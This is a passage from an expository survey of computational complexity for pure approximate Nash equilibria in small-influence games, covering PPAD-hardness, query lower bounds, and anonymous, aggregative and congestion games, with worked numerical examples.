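The mixed equilibrium doesn't need to be exact, which matters because its probabilities may be irrational. But a mixed profile in which every regret is at most ε₀ can still put a little probability on very bad strategies, and in a large population some players would draw one. We can remove these strategies first. Each player takes the probability she has placed on strategies that are worse than her best by more than some threshold t, and moves it to her best strategy. She had at most ε₀/t on the bad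 ones, since otherwise her regret would have exceeded ε₀. Everyone's moves together change any other regret by at most 2nδε₀/t. With the best choice of t, every strategy still in use is within

2√(2nδε₀)

of the best one. For δ = 1/n and ε₀ = 0.00001 this is about 0.009, so drawing from the adjusted profile gives a pure equilibrium with a tolerance of about 0.02.

### Lines with two ends

A mixed equilibrium always exists, and for games with short enough descriptions, a proposed one is easy to check. Finding one therefore can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, because the difficulty of NP-hard problems comes from not knowing whether a solution exists. Theorists instead compare search problems like this one with each other and group them by the reason a solution must exist.

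In one group of problems, called PLS, a solution exists because some quantity cannot keep improving forever. Finding a pure equilibrium in a potential game belongs to this group, as questions about pure equilibria usually do. In PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, a solution exists because every line has two ends.

The standard problem for the class PPAD is called End of the Line. Its points are the 2^k strings of k zeros and ones. One short program takes a point and returns the next point, and another returns the previous point. An arrow runs from u to v if the first program sends u to v and the second sends v back to u. No point has more than one arrow in or one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The point 00…0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other point with exactly one arrow.

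Such a point must exist, because the line that starts at 00…0 has to end somewhere. With 80-digit labels the line could have 2⁸⁰ points, and following it would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second. A faster method would have to find some pattern in the two programs.

A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast algorithm can translate it into End of the Line. It is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm can also translate End of the Line into it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

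The problem of finding an equilibrium belongs to PPAD because one proof of Brouwer's theorem finds a fixed point by following a path. In two dimensions, we cut a triangle into many small triangles and give each corner one of three colours, according to the direction in which Nash's procedure moves that point. We call an edge a door if it has one red and one blue corner. A small triangle has at most two doors, so a walk that enters through one and leaves through the other never branches. It can stop only in a triangle with a single door, which has corners of all three colours. The procedure barely moves the points in that triangle, so they are approximate equilibria.

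### Hiding a small game in a large one

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a mixed ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to ε that shrinks polynomially with the game's size. For polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each opponent, Rubinstein proved hardness for some constant ε. His constant was so small that the result did not rule out an efficient algorithm for ε = 0.001.

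*Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) raised the constant to 0.088. The result holds even if each player has two strategies and only three opponents affect her. The proof starts from logic circuits that may contain loops, where each wire carries 0, 1 or a "garbage" value. Three NOT gates in a loop have no consistent assignment of zeros and ones, just as matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Putting garbage on every wire would satisfy the NOT gates, so the proof rules this out by adding a purifying gate with one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it, and if the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

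A game can imitate such a circuit if a player who always chooses 0 or always chooses 1 represents a clean value, and a player who mixes represents garbage. A NOT gate is a player who earns 1 for choosing differently from her input. The purifying gate can be two players whose payoffs depend on the same input player, who chooses 1 with probability p. Both earn p from choosing 1. One earns 1/3 from choosing 0, and the other earns 2/3. Whatever p is, at least one of the two prefers one of her strategies by 1/6 or more, so she has a clear reason to play it.

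Goldberg and Katzman (2023) extended this difficulty to pure profiles in *PPAD-complete approximate pure Nash equilibria in Lipschitz games*, the journal version of *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*. They replace each player of a hard polymatrix game with L copies to form its population game, which lowers the influence bound to at most 1/L while payoffs remain sums of pairwise terms. A pure ε-equilibrium of the population game gives a mixed ε-equilibrium of the original, so a fast method for finding pure ε-equilibria in small-influence polymatrix games would also find mixed ε-equilibria in polymatrix games where one neighbour can greatly affect a player's payoff.

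To obtain δ of order n^(−3/4), the reduction replaces a game of k players with one of n = (k/ε)⁴ players. For k = 100 and ε = 0.05, each player becomes 160 billion copies, and the new game has 16 trillion players. The small-influence theorem guarantees that this game has a pure equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.0004, but finding one even with the looser tolerance of 0.05 would solve the original game. The number of players grows only as a fixed power of k/ε, which is slow enough for a proof of PPAD-hardness.

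The same construction seems to prove more than Goldberg and Katzman state. In a pure ε-equilibrium of the copies, each copy's strategy is within ε of the best, so the original player's mixture uses only strategies within ε of the best. Such a mixed profile is called well-supported. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding one in a polymatrix game with two strategies per player is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, so finding the pure profile should be too. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3. If δ is small enough, sampling from its output gives a pure profile in which every regret is barely above 1/3. The boundary between easy and hard tolerances for these games is therefore at 1/3.

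Settling for a profile that satisfies nearly everyone would not make the search easy if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture implies that it is hard to find a mixed profile of a polymatrix game in which all but a small constant share of players have small regrets. If only one copy in 10,000 in a population game has a regret above ε, then at most 1% of the groups can have more than 1% of their copies with regrets above ε. Every other original player has a regret of at most ε + 0.01, because her regret is the average of her copies' regrets. So anyone who could satisfy nearly all the copies could also satisfy nearly all the original players, which the conjecture implies is hard.

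### Choosing pure strategies without chance

A PPAD-complete search problem must be PPAD-hard and also belong to PPAD. Showing that it belongs means translating it into End of the Line without using chance. Goldberg and Katzman therefore extract the pure profile deterministically. We can follow their method in a polymatrix game with a million players, two strategies each and δ = 1/n. A player's gap is the difference between the payoffs from her two strategies.

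The method starts from a mixed profile in which no regret exceeds δ/8. Anyone with a gap above 0.0005 must be playing her worse strategy with probability below 0.00025, and she drops it. Together, these moves change any other player's gap by at most 0.0005, so everyone who still mixes has a gap of at most 0.001.

The method then goes through the players who still mix, one at a time, and gives each a definite strategy. It chooses the strategy that limits a running total, the sum of the squared gaps of all players whose gap has at some point been 0.001 or less, even if the other strategy would be better for the player. Each gap changes linearly with one player's probability, with a slope of at most 2δ, so the total changes by a linear term plus a quadratic term of at most n(2δ)², or 0.000004. At least one of the two possible moves, to 0 or to 1, does not increase the linear term, so each step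 adds at most 0.000004, and a million steps add at most 4. Players who join the total add at most 0.000001 each, or 1 altogether, so the final total is at most 5.

Players who never joined the total have kept their better strategy throughout and have no regret. Among the others, at most about 6,800 can have a gap above 0.027, because the squares of that many such gaps sum to 5. The players with gaps above 0.027 all switch to their better strategies at once, which changes any regret by at most 6,800 · 2δ, or about 0.014. Every regret is then at most 0.041.

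With more than two strategies, the method replaces the squared gap with the variance of payoffs among each player's competitive strategies. Its tolerance is 6δ · (n²m ln 3m)^(1/3). For a million players with ten strategies each, this is 0.19, whereas the existence theorem gives 0.012.

The method loses accuracy because a bound on the sum of squares limits the average gap but allows a few thousand large ones. Exponentials penalise large deviations much more heavily. For each payoff, we take the exponential of a large multiple of its deviation from its expected value, once for deviations above and once for deviations below. In a polymatrix game, the expected value of each exponential is a product with one factor for each opponent, so we can compute it. The sum of these expected values starts below the level that a single large deviation would produce. If we fix the players' strategies one at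 a time without letting the sum rise, no large deviation can occur, so deterministic extraction is almost as accurate as the existence theorem.

| For a million players, two strategies and δ = 1/n | Tolerance ε |
|---|---|
| Existence, by Azrieli and Shmaya's formula | 0.011 |
| Existence, by McDiarmid's inequality | 0.0055 |
| Extraction by squared gaps | 0.041 |
| Extraction by exponentials | 0.0065 |

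The last figure combines the 0.001 left over from the adjusted mixed profile with the 0.0055 from the deviations.

### Where the search is PPAD-complete

Together, the two halves show that finding a pure ε-equilibrium in a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete for some constant ε when δ is of order n^(−3/4). Goldberg and Katzman describe the problem's complexity for δ of order ε/n^α as follows.

| α | Is a pure ε-equilibrium guaranteed? | How hard is the search? |
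|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | no | – |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | yes | PPAD-hard, perhaps harder |
| between 2/3 and 1 | yes | PPAD-complete |
| above 1 | yes | easy, since everyone can play a best reply to any profile |

The uncertainty between 1/2 and 2/3 comes from the loss of accuracy in the squared-gap method. Extraction by exponentials also works in this range, which would make the search PPAD-complete for every α between 1/2 and 1. Goldberg and Katzman doubted that anyone would soon prove deterministic extraction impossible there. Such a proof would show that randomised algorithms can do some task in polynomial time that deterministic ones can't, and many theorists believe no such task exists.

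The theorem also shows hardness for δ = 1/n, but only if the tolerance ε shrinks as the number of players n grows. Rescaling the payoffs turns the hard games with δ of order n^(−3/4) and constant ε into hard games with δ = 1/n and ε of order n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million players.

### Games given as programs

A polymatrix game is given as a list of payoff contributions, so a mixed profile's expected payoffs can be computed exactly. Other games are given as a program or circuit that takes a pure profile and returns everyone's payoff. Goldberg and Katzman show only that finding pure equilibria in these games is in a randomised version of PPAD, because computing expected payoffs without randomness may be impossible.

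Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and one player earns δ if a test program answers "yes" to the string of the others' choices, and 0 if it answers "no". Any one opponent can change her payoff by at most δ. If the others all toss fair coins, her expected payoff is δ times the share of strings for which the answer is "yes". A deterministic method that could estimate this payoff to within δ/5 could distinguish a program that never answers "yes" from one that does so for at least half of all strings. Doing that in polynomial time for every program would prove that P = RP, meaning that any problem a randomised algorithm with one-sided error can solve in polynomial time can also be solved by a deterministic algorithm in polynomial time. Many theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If the game is a black box, no deterministic method can distinguish the two cases with a reasonable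 number of queries, since it may see only "no" answers in both.

Random sampling estimates the same payoff easily. To use it within PPAD's framework, Goldberg and Katzman draw the samples once, before the search begins, and keep them fixed. The estimates must be accurate for all of the exponentially many mixed profiles that the search might visit. This requires few extra samples, because the number grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of failure shrinks. With 100 players and two strategies each, lowering that chance from 1% to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 62 times as many samples. Once the search produces an approximate mixed equilibrium, the usual draws turn it into a pure one. The program gives exact payoffs for pure profiles, so checking a draw needs no randomness.

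Randomised PPAD has two natural definitions. A randomised program could translate the whole problem into one End of the Line puzzle, or it could solve many puzzles in turn and use each answer to write the next. Goldberg and Katzman prove that the definitions are equivalent. Once the random bits are fixed, they join the puzzles into one by starting the second puzzle's line wherever the first puzzle's line ends. But the first puzzle may contain other lines, whose starting points also count as solutions. So they attach a copy of the second puzzle with its arrows reversed to each of these starting points. The copy leads into the starting point, which is then in the middle of a longer line. The only ends that remain are points that solve both puzzles.

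They require the translation to succeed with probability at least 2/3. *Randomized separations in black-box TFNP* (2026) allows a much lower probability, which may shrink like one over a power of the input's length, and calls this the most common definition. The choice matters little for pure equilibria, since anyone can check whether a profile is an equilibrium and try again if it isn't.

### How many questions a black box needs

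PPAD-hardness concerns computing time, and it applies even when the whole game is known. A polymatrix game with 1,000 players and two strategies each is described by about 4 million pairwise payoff contributions, and an algorithm that knows them all still has to compute an equilibrium. For a black-box game, the payoff queries alone may take too long, and lower bounds on their number don't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

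*Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, which Goldberg and Katzman published in 2021, proves such a bound for games with two strategies per player. If ε is below a certain constant ε₀, and δ is small enough for a pure ε-equilibrium to be guaranteed, then any randomised algorithm that finds one with reasonable probability needs at least about

δ² · 2^(c·nδ/ε)

queries, where c is a positive constant.

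The proof again hides a small game inside a large one. Babichenko had proved that in general games with k players, finding a well-supported ε₀-equilibrium takes a number of queries exponential in k, even for randomised algorithms. Multiplying the payoffs by ε/ε₀ turns a tolerance of ε₀ into one of ε and lowers the influence bound to ε/ε₀. We then replace each player with enough copies to lower the influence to δ, which takes ε/(ε₀δ) copies. So a population of n can hide a game with

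k = ε₀ · nδ/ε

players, and the exponent in the bound is proportional to that number.

An algorithm that found pure equilibria in the large game with few queries would also solve the hidden game. To answer a query about the copies, we need each original player's expected payoff from her two strategies against the shares in the other groups. This takes only 2k estimates, however many copies there are, and we can make each one by sampling outcomes of the hidden game. The estimates have small errors, but they are the exact payoffs of a slightly different game, whose influence bound is at most 1.5 times as large. Every pure ε/2-equilibrium of that game is a pure ε-equilibrium of the intended one.

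The next table gives the size of nδ/ε, the part of the exponent that depends on the game.

| Players | δ at the largest value the existence theorem allows | δ = 1/n and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 million | 91 | 10 |
| 100 million | 794 | 10 |

When δ is as large as the theorem allows, the exponent grows roughly like √(n/log n), so the number of queries soon becomes impossibly large. At δ = 1/n the exponent is c/ε regardless of n, because the hidden game has only ε₀/ε players and an algorithm could query all of its outcomes. The factor δ² reduces the bound further, to 2^(c/ε)/n², which for fixed ε is less than one query once n is large. The bound is therefore informative at δ = 1/n only if ε shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log n.

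That leaves open how many queries it takes to find a pure ε-equilibrium in a black-box game with δ = 1/n and a fixed ε, such as 0.1. The gradual method of Goldberg, Marmolejo-Cossío and Wu finds mixed profiles with regrets close to 1/8, using a number of queries that grows only with log n. Removing the bad strategies from a mixed 1/8-equilibrium, as described above, gives a guarantee of only 2√(2/8) = 1, which every profile satisfies. Reaching a pure tolerance of 0.1 this way would require mixed regrets of at most 0.00125, even before counting the error from the draws. Goldberg and Katzman listed the range in which ε is at least of order nδ as an open question in 2021, and nobody appears to have settled it since.

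Real populations often contain a few large players among many small ones, such as the institutions and individual traders in a financial market, an example from the 2021 paper. The paper shows that the sum of the players' influences determines, up to a polynomial factor, how many queries are needed to find a mixed equilibrium. For example, suppose that 999 traders each have an influence of 0.0005 and one institution has an influence of 0.5, so the sum is about 1 and the average is 0.001. Replacing the institution with 500 copies that each have an influence of 0.001 gives a game of 1,499 players in which nobody has much influence. An algorithm for small-influence games can solve this game, and the split among the copies then gives the institution's strategy. The institution may have to mix even if every copy plays a pure strategy.

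### Anonymous games and precision

Small influence also limits how precise the mixed equilibrium has to be. When δ = 1/n, removing the bad strategies leaves only those with payoffs within 2√(2ε₀) of the best, so a fixed ε₀ is enough for any number of players.

According to Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, precision makes the search hard in anonymous games without small influence. In these games, one more commuter on a route may change another's payoff from 1 to 0. A pure approximate equilibrium may not exist, but a mixed one always does. For any fixed number of strategies, earlier algorithms find mixed equilibria in polynomial time when the tolerance is n^(−a) for a fixed a between 0 and 1. Liu proves that at a tolerance of 1/n, even with only three strategies, any deterministic algorithm takes roughly n^(log n) time or more if the exponential time hypothesis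 for PPAD holds. Known algorithms take similar time, so under that hypothesis there is little room for improvement at that tolerance.

Anonymous payoffs depend only on how many people choose each strategy, but the probabilities of different counts still contain information about individuals. Suppose two commuters each take a route independently with probability 1/2, or one always takes it and the other never does. The expected number on the route is 1 in both cases. But both commuters take the route a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second, so a payoff that depends on whether both are there distinguishes the two cases. Liu gives every player her own reference probabilities and designs payoffs that change when one player's probabilities move slightly away from her reference. An anonymous game can then imitate a game in which it matters who does what.

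Inferring one player's behaviour from the counts requires very accurate payoffs, so a larger tolerance hides that behaviour. In an anonymous game with δ = 1/n, the draws work from a mixed equilibrium with a fixed tolerance, and such an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

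## In which games can one be found quickly?

A pure ε-equilibrium can be found quickly in games with helpful structure, such as anonymous games and potential games. In an anonymous game, we can guess how many players choose each strategy and then work out who should choose what. In a potential game, every improving move raises the same quantity, so players who keep improving must eventually stop. Small influence alone isn't enough for either method, and the best fast method for general small-influence games has a much weaker guarantee than the existence theorem.

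### Guessing the counts

Suppose 1,000 people choose among three beaches, and each person's payoff depends only on her own choice and on how many others go to each beach. There are about 10⁴⁷⁷ profiles but only 501,501 ways to split the total of 1,000 into a head count for each beach.

Suppose we fix a division, such as 400 people at the first beach, 350 at the second and 250 at the third. Anyone at the first beach then faces 399, 350 and 250 others at the three beaches, so we can calculate her regret there without knowing who the others are. For each person, we list the beaches where her regret would be at most ε. We then have to fill the beaches with 400, 350 and 250 people, sending each person to a beach on her list.

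This is a maximum-flow problem, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Each person sends one unit to a beach on her list, and each beach can receive only as many units as the division allows. For example, suppose four people must fill two places at the first beach and one each at the second and third. Ann is willing to go to the first or second beach, Cleo to the first or third, and Ben and Dan only to the first. If Ann and Ben take the first beach and Cleo the third, Dan has nowhere to go. A flow algorithm then moves Ann to the second beach, which frees a place for Dan. Such algorithms either find an assignment or show that none exists.

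Trying every division therefore finds a pure ε-equilibrium whenever the game has one, for any ε ≥ 0. We need the influence bound only to know in advance that the search will succeed when ε = 2mδ. We can also repeat the search with smaller tolerances to find the pure profile that is an ε-equilibrium for the smallest ε.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou pointed out in 2007 that the number of divisions is about the same as the length of a payoff table, so the search takes reasonable time compared with reading the game. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* describes their method as a reduction to maximum flow. According to *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2016), finding a pure 2mδ-equilibrium takes time roughly n + m times the length of the game's description.

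With three beaches, that description contains about 1.5 billion payoffs. With ten, there are about 3 · 10²¹ ways to divide the players, so the method is practical only when there are few strategies. If players come in several types, we must guess the counts for each type separately, which multiplies the exponent of n by the number of types.

### Two strategies

In anonymous games with two strategies, the possible counts of players choosing each strategy lie on a line, so a binary search can skip most of them. Goldberg and Turchetta (2015) use this in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* to find a pure 3δ-equilibrium.

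Suppose people either go out or stay home, and let W(x) be the number who would prefer to go out if x others were out. If W(0) = 0, everyone staying home is an exact equilibrium. If W(n − 1) = n, everyone going out is one. Otherwise, W(x) is above x when x = 0 and no higher than x when x = n − 1. We check the midpoint and keep a half in which W(x) still starts above x and ends no higher than x. Repeating this leads to two neighbouring numbers with

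W(x) ≥ x + 1 and W(x + 1) ≤ x + 1.

We then send exactly x + 1 people out. Each of them sees x others out, and each person at home sees x + 1. Everyone who prefers going out in both cases goes, and there are at most x + 1 such people. Everyone who prefers staying home in both cases stays, which leaves at least x + 1 people who could go. The rest change their minds between the two cases, so we send out as many of them as we need to reach x + 1. For each of them, the difference between the two payoffs changes sign from one case to the other but changes by at most 2δ, so none of them has a regret above 2δ.

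With exact payoffs, the tolerance is 2δ. Goldberg and Turchetta's 3δ comes from a version that also allows payoff errors of up to e and guarantees a tolerance of 3(δ + e).

Their search takes about 4 log₂ n rounds, each of which requires everyone's payoff from one strategy at one count. For the town of 10,001 people with one restaurant, that is about 540,000 payoffs out of 200 million. In that game, though, the search ends almost immediately at the equilibrium in which everyone stays home, because nobody wants to be the only diner. To find an equilibrium in which some people go out, we can start with the range from 5,000 to 10,000 other diners, since everyone wants to go out at the lower end and nobody does at the upper end. Halving this range 13 times leads to the exact equilibrium with 5,042 diners.

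Finding an exact equilibrium would take far more queries. The full version of the paper, *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014), considers a game like the one with conformists and contrarians at two cafés, in which at least half the players randomise in every exact equilibrium. The number of people at each café can then take at least n/2 different values, and whether a randomising player is indifferent depends on her payoffs at all of them. An algorithm must therefore read a fixed share of the payoff table, which has 2n² entries.

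The full version also shows why halving works less well with more strategies. If all players receive the same payoff, and it depends only on how many choose each strategy, a pure equilibrium is a local peak of the payoff on the grid of possible counts. Finding an exact one takes about log n payoff queries with two strategies, but a deterministic algorithm needs about n queries with three and n² with four. With two strategies the counts lie on a line, so if the payoff is rising at one point and falling at a later one, there must be a peak between them. With three they lie on a plane, where a rising path can go around the points already checked.

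Players can also find an equilibrium by themselves. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) reports that Babichenko designed a best-reply process that reaches a pure approximate equilibrium in about n log n steps in small-influence anonymous games with two strategies. If one randomly chosen player moves at each step, it takes about that many steps for everyone to have a turn, or roughly 7,500 for 1,000 players.

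The process works because only one number has to settle, the number of people out. That number tends to rise when more people want to go out than are out, and to fall when fewer do, so it ends up fluctuating close to the point where the two are equal. In matching pennies between 50 men and 50 women, two numbers have to settle, how many men and how many women play heads, and each can keep changing in response to the other indefinitely.

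### Games that depend on a summary

In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on her own strategy and on a summary of everyone's choices, such as total demand or the average price. Anonymous games are a special case in which the summary is the number of players choosing each strategy. Aggregative games can also let some players affect the summary more than others.

Suppose 10,000 households each choose when to run their appliances. A household's payoff depends on its own choice and on total demand at the peak hour, measured as a share of the grid's capacity. Large households use more power than small ones, so the game isn't anonymous. No household can change the share by more than 0.0001, and payoffs change by no more than the share does.

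We can guess the total to the nearest 0.001, which takes 1,001 guesses. For each guess, we list the options that would be within 0.001 of each household's best at that total. We start with each household on the listed option that uses the least power at the peak, then switch households one by one to the listed option that uses the most. The total rises in steps of at most 0.0001, so if the guess is achievable, the total passes very close to it and we can stop there.

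At least one guess must work. If households can split themselves between options, as in the proof for anonymous games, some total has everyone using best replies, and one of our guesses is within 0.0005 of it. After allowing for all the errors, no household in the resulting pure profile has a regret above about 0.0025. With two options per household, the general small-influence theorem guarantees only that some pure profile keeps every regret to at most 0.092, and it gives no fast method for finding that profile.

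If the summary consists of several numbers, we have to guess them all, so the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the summary. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* credits Cummings and colleagues with using a concentration argument to extend the results for anonymous games to this wider class.

### When one player can make payoffs jump

Without the influence bound, the search through the counts still works, but it may show that no pure ε-equilibrium exists for any useful ε, as in the game whose payoffs depend on whether the number of heads is odd or even. For these games, researchers look for mixed equilibria instead.

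One approach lowers the influence bound with small random errors, as described earlier. Goldberg and Turchetta make every player choose the strategy she did not intend with a small probability ζ, so one person's move changes anyone's expected payoff by at most about 1/(ζ√n). A binary search finds a pure equilibrium of the game with errors, which is a mixed approximate equilibrium of the original game. The errors lower each player's expected payoff by up to about ζ, so the total tolerance is about ζ + 1/(ζ√n). This is smallest when ζ is about n^(−1/4), and the tolerance is then also about n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 10,000 players and 0.03 for a million. Cheng and colleagues extended the method to any number of strategies and improved the tolerance to about n^(−1/3).

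A polynomial-time method reaches a tolerance of n^(−a) for any a below 1. It relies on equilibria in which every player randomises a little, so that the counts vary by a reasonable amount. Their distribution is then close to a bell curve, and a few summary numbers nearly determine it, so the algorithm can try all the relevant distributions instead of all the mixed profiles. As the tolerance approaches 1/n, the counts may hardly vary, and there are too many distributions to try.

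Cheng and colleagues showed that if a fast algorithm could find mixed equilibria with tolerance n^(−c), for some c even slightly above 1, it could also find much more accurate ones. We could add dummy players, who always choose the same strategy and whom everyone else ignores, until n^(−c) was as small as we liked. For example, we could expand a game with 100 players to a million, and the algorithm would solve it with tolerance 1,000,000^(−c) instead of 100^(−c).

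Liu's lower bound of roughly n^(log n) time for three strategies already applies at 1/n. The proof turns an End of the Line puzzle described by M bits into an anonymous game with about 2^√M players. If solving the puzzle takes about 2^M steps, then so does solving the game, and 2^M is n^(log₂ n) when n = 2^√M. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but slower than exponentially.

Liu's hardness result is compatible with the fast search for pure equilibria because, in Liu's games, one person's move can push a payoff across a threshold. In an anonymous game with three strategies, searching through the counts always finds a pure 6δ-equilibrium. If δ were at most 1/(6n), that profile would meet Liu's tolerance, so the influence bound δ must be larger in the hard games. Even when δ is 1/n, the search guarantees only 6/n, and the problem is easy at that tolerance. In some games, such as the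 café game, no pure profile is more accurate than δ, so greater accuracy requires mixed strategies.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015) proved in *Approximate Nash equilibria in anonymous games* that anonymous games with two strategies always have an approximate mixed equilibrium in which either only a few players randomise or everyone who randomises does so with the same probabilities.

### Small influence without anonymity

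In a general small-influence game, each player's payoff may depend on different people, so there is no short list of counts to guess. In the fastest known method for two strategies and δ = 1/n, by Goldberg, Marmolejo-Cossío and Wu, each player sees only her own payoffs and adjusts her own probabilities, without trying to learn the game.

Their simplest version takes one step. Everyone starts by playing both strategies with probability ½. A player whose better strategy is ahead by more than 0.085 raises its probability to 0.729, and everyone else stays put. Since each opponent's probability changes by at most 0.229, each payoff changes by at most 0.229 too, and the gap between a player's two payoffs changes by at most 0.458. There are three cases to check:

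| Player | Largest gap afterwards | Probability on the worse strategy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at ½ | 0.085 + 0.458 = 0.543 | 0.5 | 0.272 |
| Moved, and her preference is unchanged | 1 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Moved, and her preference has reversed | 0.458 − 0.085 = 0.373 | 0.729 | 0.272 |

The two numbers in the rule, 0.085 and 0.229, make the three regrets equal, apart from rounding. The refinements described earlier lower the tolerance to ¼ and then close to ⅛, and a little communication between players lowers it slightly further.

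The number of queries grows only with log n, but the constant is large. The formula requires about 10 million random outcomes for each mixed profile to estimate payoffs to within 0.05 for a million players, with a 1% chance of failure.

The gap between this method and the existence theorem widens as the population grows:

| Players | Pure ε that must exist | ε the fast method approaches, in mixed strategies |
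|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| 1 million | 0.011 | 0.125 |
| 100 million | 0.0013 | 0.125 |

Below about 5,000 players, the fast method guarantees a smaller error than the existence result for pure equilibria, although exact mixed equilibria exist at every size. Above that, the existence result guarantees the smaller error by a growing margin, and random draws from the fast method's mixed answer can't produce a good pure profile. With many strategies per player, *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* reports a method that only guarantees an error just above ¾.

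Part of this gap probably can't be closed, because the search is PPAD-hard at tolerances of order n^(−1/4). The case of a fixed tolerance below ⅛ is still open.

### A quantity that always rises

The proof that potential games have pure equilibria also gives a method for finding one. The best-known potential games are congestion games, in which players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource becomes slower as more players use it.

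Robert Rosenthal found in 1973 that when one driver changes route, a single number called the potential changes by the same amount as her travel time. The potential is a total over all roads, and a road with k drivers contributes the sum of the delays it would have with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to k. When a driver leaves a road with five drivers, the potential falls by that road's delay at five, which is the delay she was experiencing. When she joins a road with three drivers, it rises by that road's delay at four, which is the delay she will face.

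Every improving move lowers this total, and there are only finitely many profiles, so the moves must end at a pure Nash equilibrium. If we use payoffs instead of delays, we can negate the potential so that it rises with each improving move.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we accept a tolerance ε, the walk is also short. We can get from any profile to any other by switching at most n players, and each switch changes the potential by at most 1, so the potential never varies by more than n. If players move only when they gain more than ε, each move shifts the potential by more than ε in the same direction, so they stop after fewer than n/ε moves. With 1,000 players and ε = 0.05, that is fewer than 20,000 moves. This bound doesn't depend on the number of strategies or on δ.

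The argument needs a potential that changes by exactly as much as the mover's payoff, not just one that rises with every improvement. Suppose each of n players has two strategies, and we list all 2ⁿ profiles in an order where neighbours differ in one player's choice. We pay each player 1 if the current profile comes later in the list than the one she would reach by switching, and 0 otherwise. Every improving move leads to a later place in the list, so the players can't cycle. But they may go through the whole list one profile at a time, with the mover gaining 1 each time. With 30 players, this takes more than a billion moves.

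### Why exact equilibria can still be hard

Even with an exact potential, the walk can be exponentially long when ε = 0, because the gains can be tiny. Suppose people divide themselves between two rooms. Any two people dislike each other by the same amount, which can differ from pair to pair, and each person's payoff is her total dislike of the people in the other room. The potential is the total dislike between people in different rooms. If dislikes are whole numbers of up to 12 digits, a move might raise a total in the trillions by only 1. In some games of this kind, every sequence of improving moves from a certain starting point to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

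This is typical of problems in PLS, where we can quickly find an improvement or confirm that there is none, but may need a great many improvements. Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete, as Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*. So if any method, not only a walk of improving moves, could always find one quickly, every problem in PLS could be solved quickly. Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is complete for a smaller class, the problems in both PLS and PPAD.

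A pure equilibrium can be found quickly in congestion games where all drivers travel between the same two points. We replace each road with parallel lanes that hold one driver each, and give the lanes the road's delays at one driver, two drivers and so on. Sending n drivers through these lanes with the least total delay minimises the potential, and standard flow algorithms can find such a routing in polynomial time. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also mention a result of Igal Milchtaich for people who each choose one road and may dislike crowding to different degrees. This game may have no potential, but a greedy algorithm still finds an exact pure equilibrium.

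An equilibrium found this way may not be sensible. Suppose two people each earn 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a pure equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. Trembling-hand perfection, introduced by Reinhard Selten, rules this out by requiring each person's choice to remain best when the other has a small chance of making a mistake. If there is any chance that the other person will choose A, A is better.

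Anagnostides and colleagues found that requiring a pure equilibrium to be perfect usually makes the search no harder. Finding a pure perfect equilibrium is also PLS-complete, and it takes polynomial time when all drivers share the same start and destination. But in some games best replies reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly and a perfect one only after exponentially many steps, and in others the reverse is true. Checking an answer can also become harder, since verifying that a given profile is perfect is NP-hard even with three players who always receive the same payoff.

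### Tolerance as a ratio, and heavier players

In the bound of n/ε moves, ε is regret as a fraction of the longest possible journey time. If that journey takes ten hours, ε = 0.05 allows half an hour of regret, which is too loose to be useful for someone with a ten-minute commute. Research on congestion games therefore often uses a relative standard, under which nobody could cut her travel time by more than a factor of α.

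This standard is much harder to meet. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that, for general delay functions, finding such a profile is PLS-complete however large the fixed α. If delays grow in proportion to traffic, an algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues (2011) finds one in polynomial time with α just above 2. It also works, with a larger α, when delays grow like a fixed power of traffic. Best replies find one quickly when all players have the same options and one more user never multiplies a delay by more than a fixed factor.

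In a weighted congestion game, some players add more traffic than others, as a lorry adds more than a car. Rosenthal's sum no longer works, because a road's delay depends on which drivers are on it. If delays grow in proportion to traffic, there is another potential that works, which changes by the mover's weight times the change in her travel time. With 900 cars of weight 1 and 100 lorries of weight 3, this potential varies by at most 1,200. Each move that cuts the mover's travel time by more than 0.05 lowers the potential by more than 0.05, so the walk takes fewer than 24,000 moves.

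For faster-growing delays, a pure equilibrium may not exist even with two drivers. If delays are polynomials of degree d, there is always a profile in which nobody can improve by more than a factor of d, but in some games no profile achieves a factor much below √d. These failures occur only when some vehicles make up a large share of the traffic. When every vehicle is a tiny share and there are only a few roads, the game is aggregative, and an approximate equilibrium can be found quickly by guessing the traffic on each road, for any smoothly growing delay.

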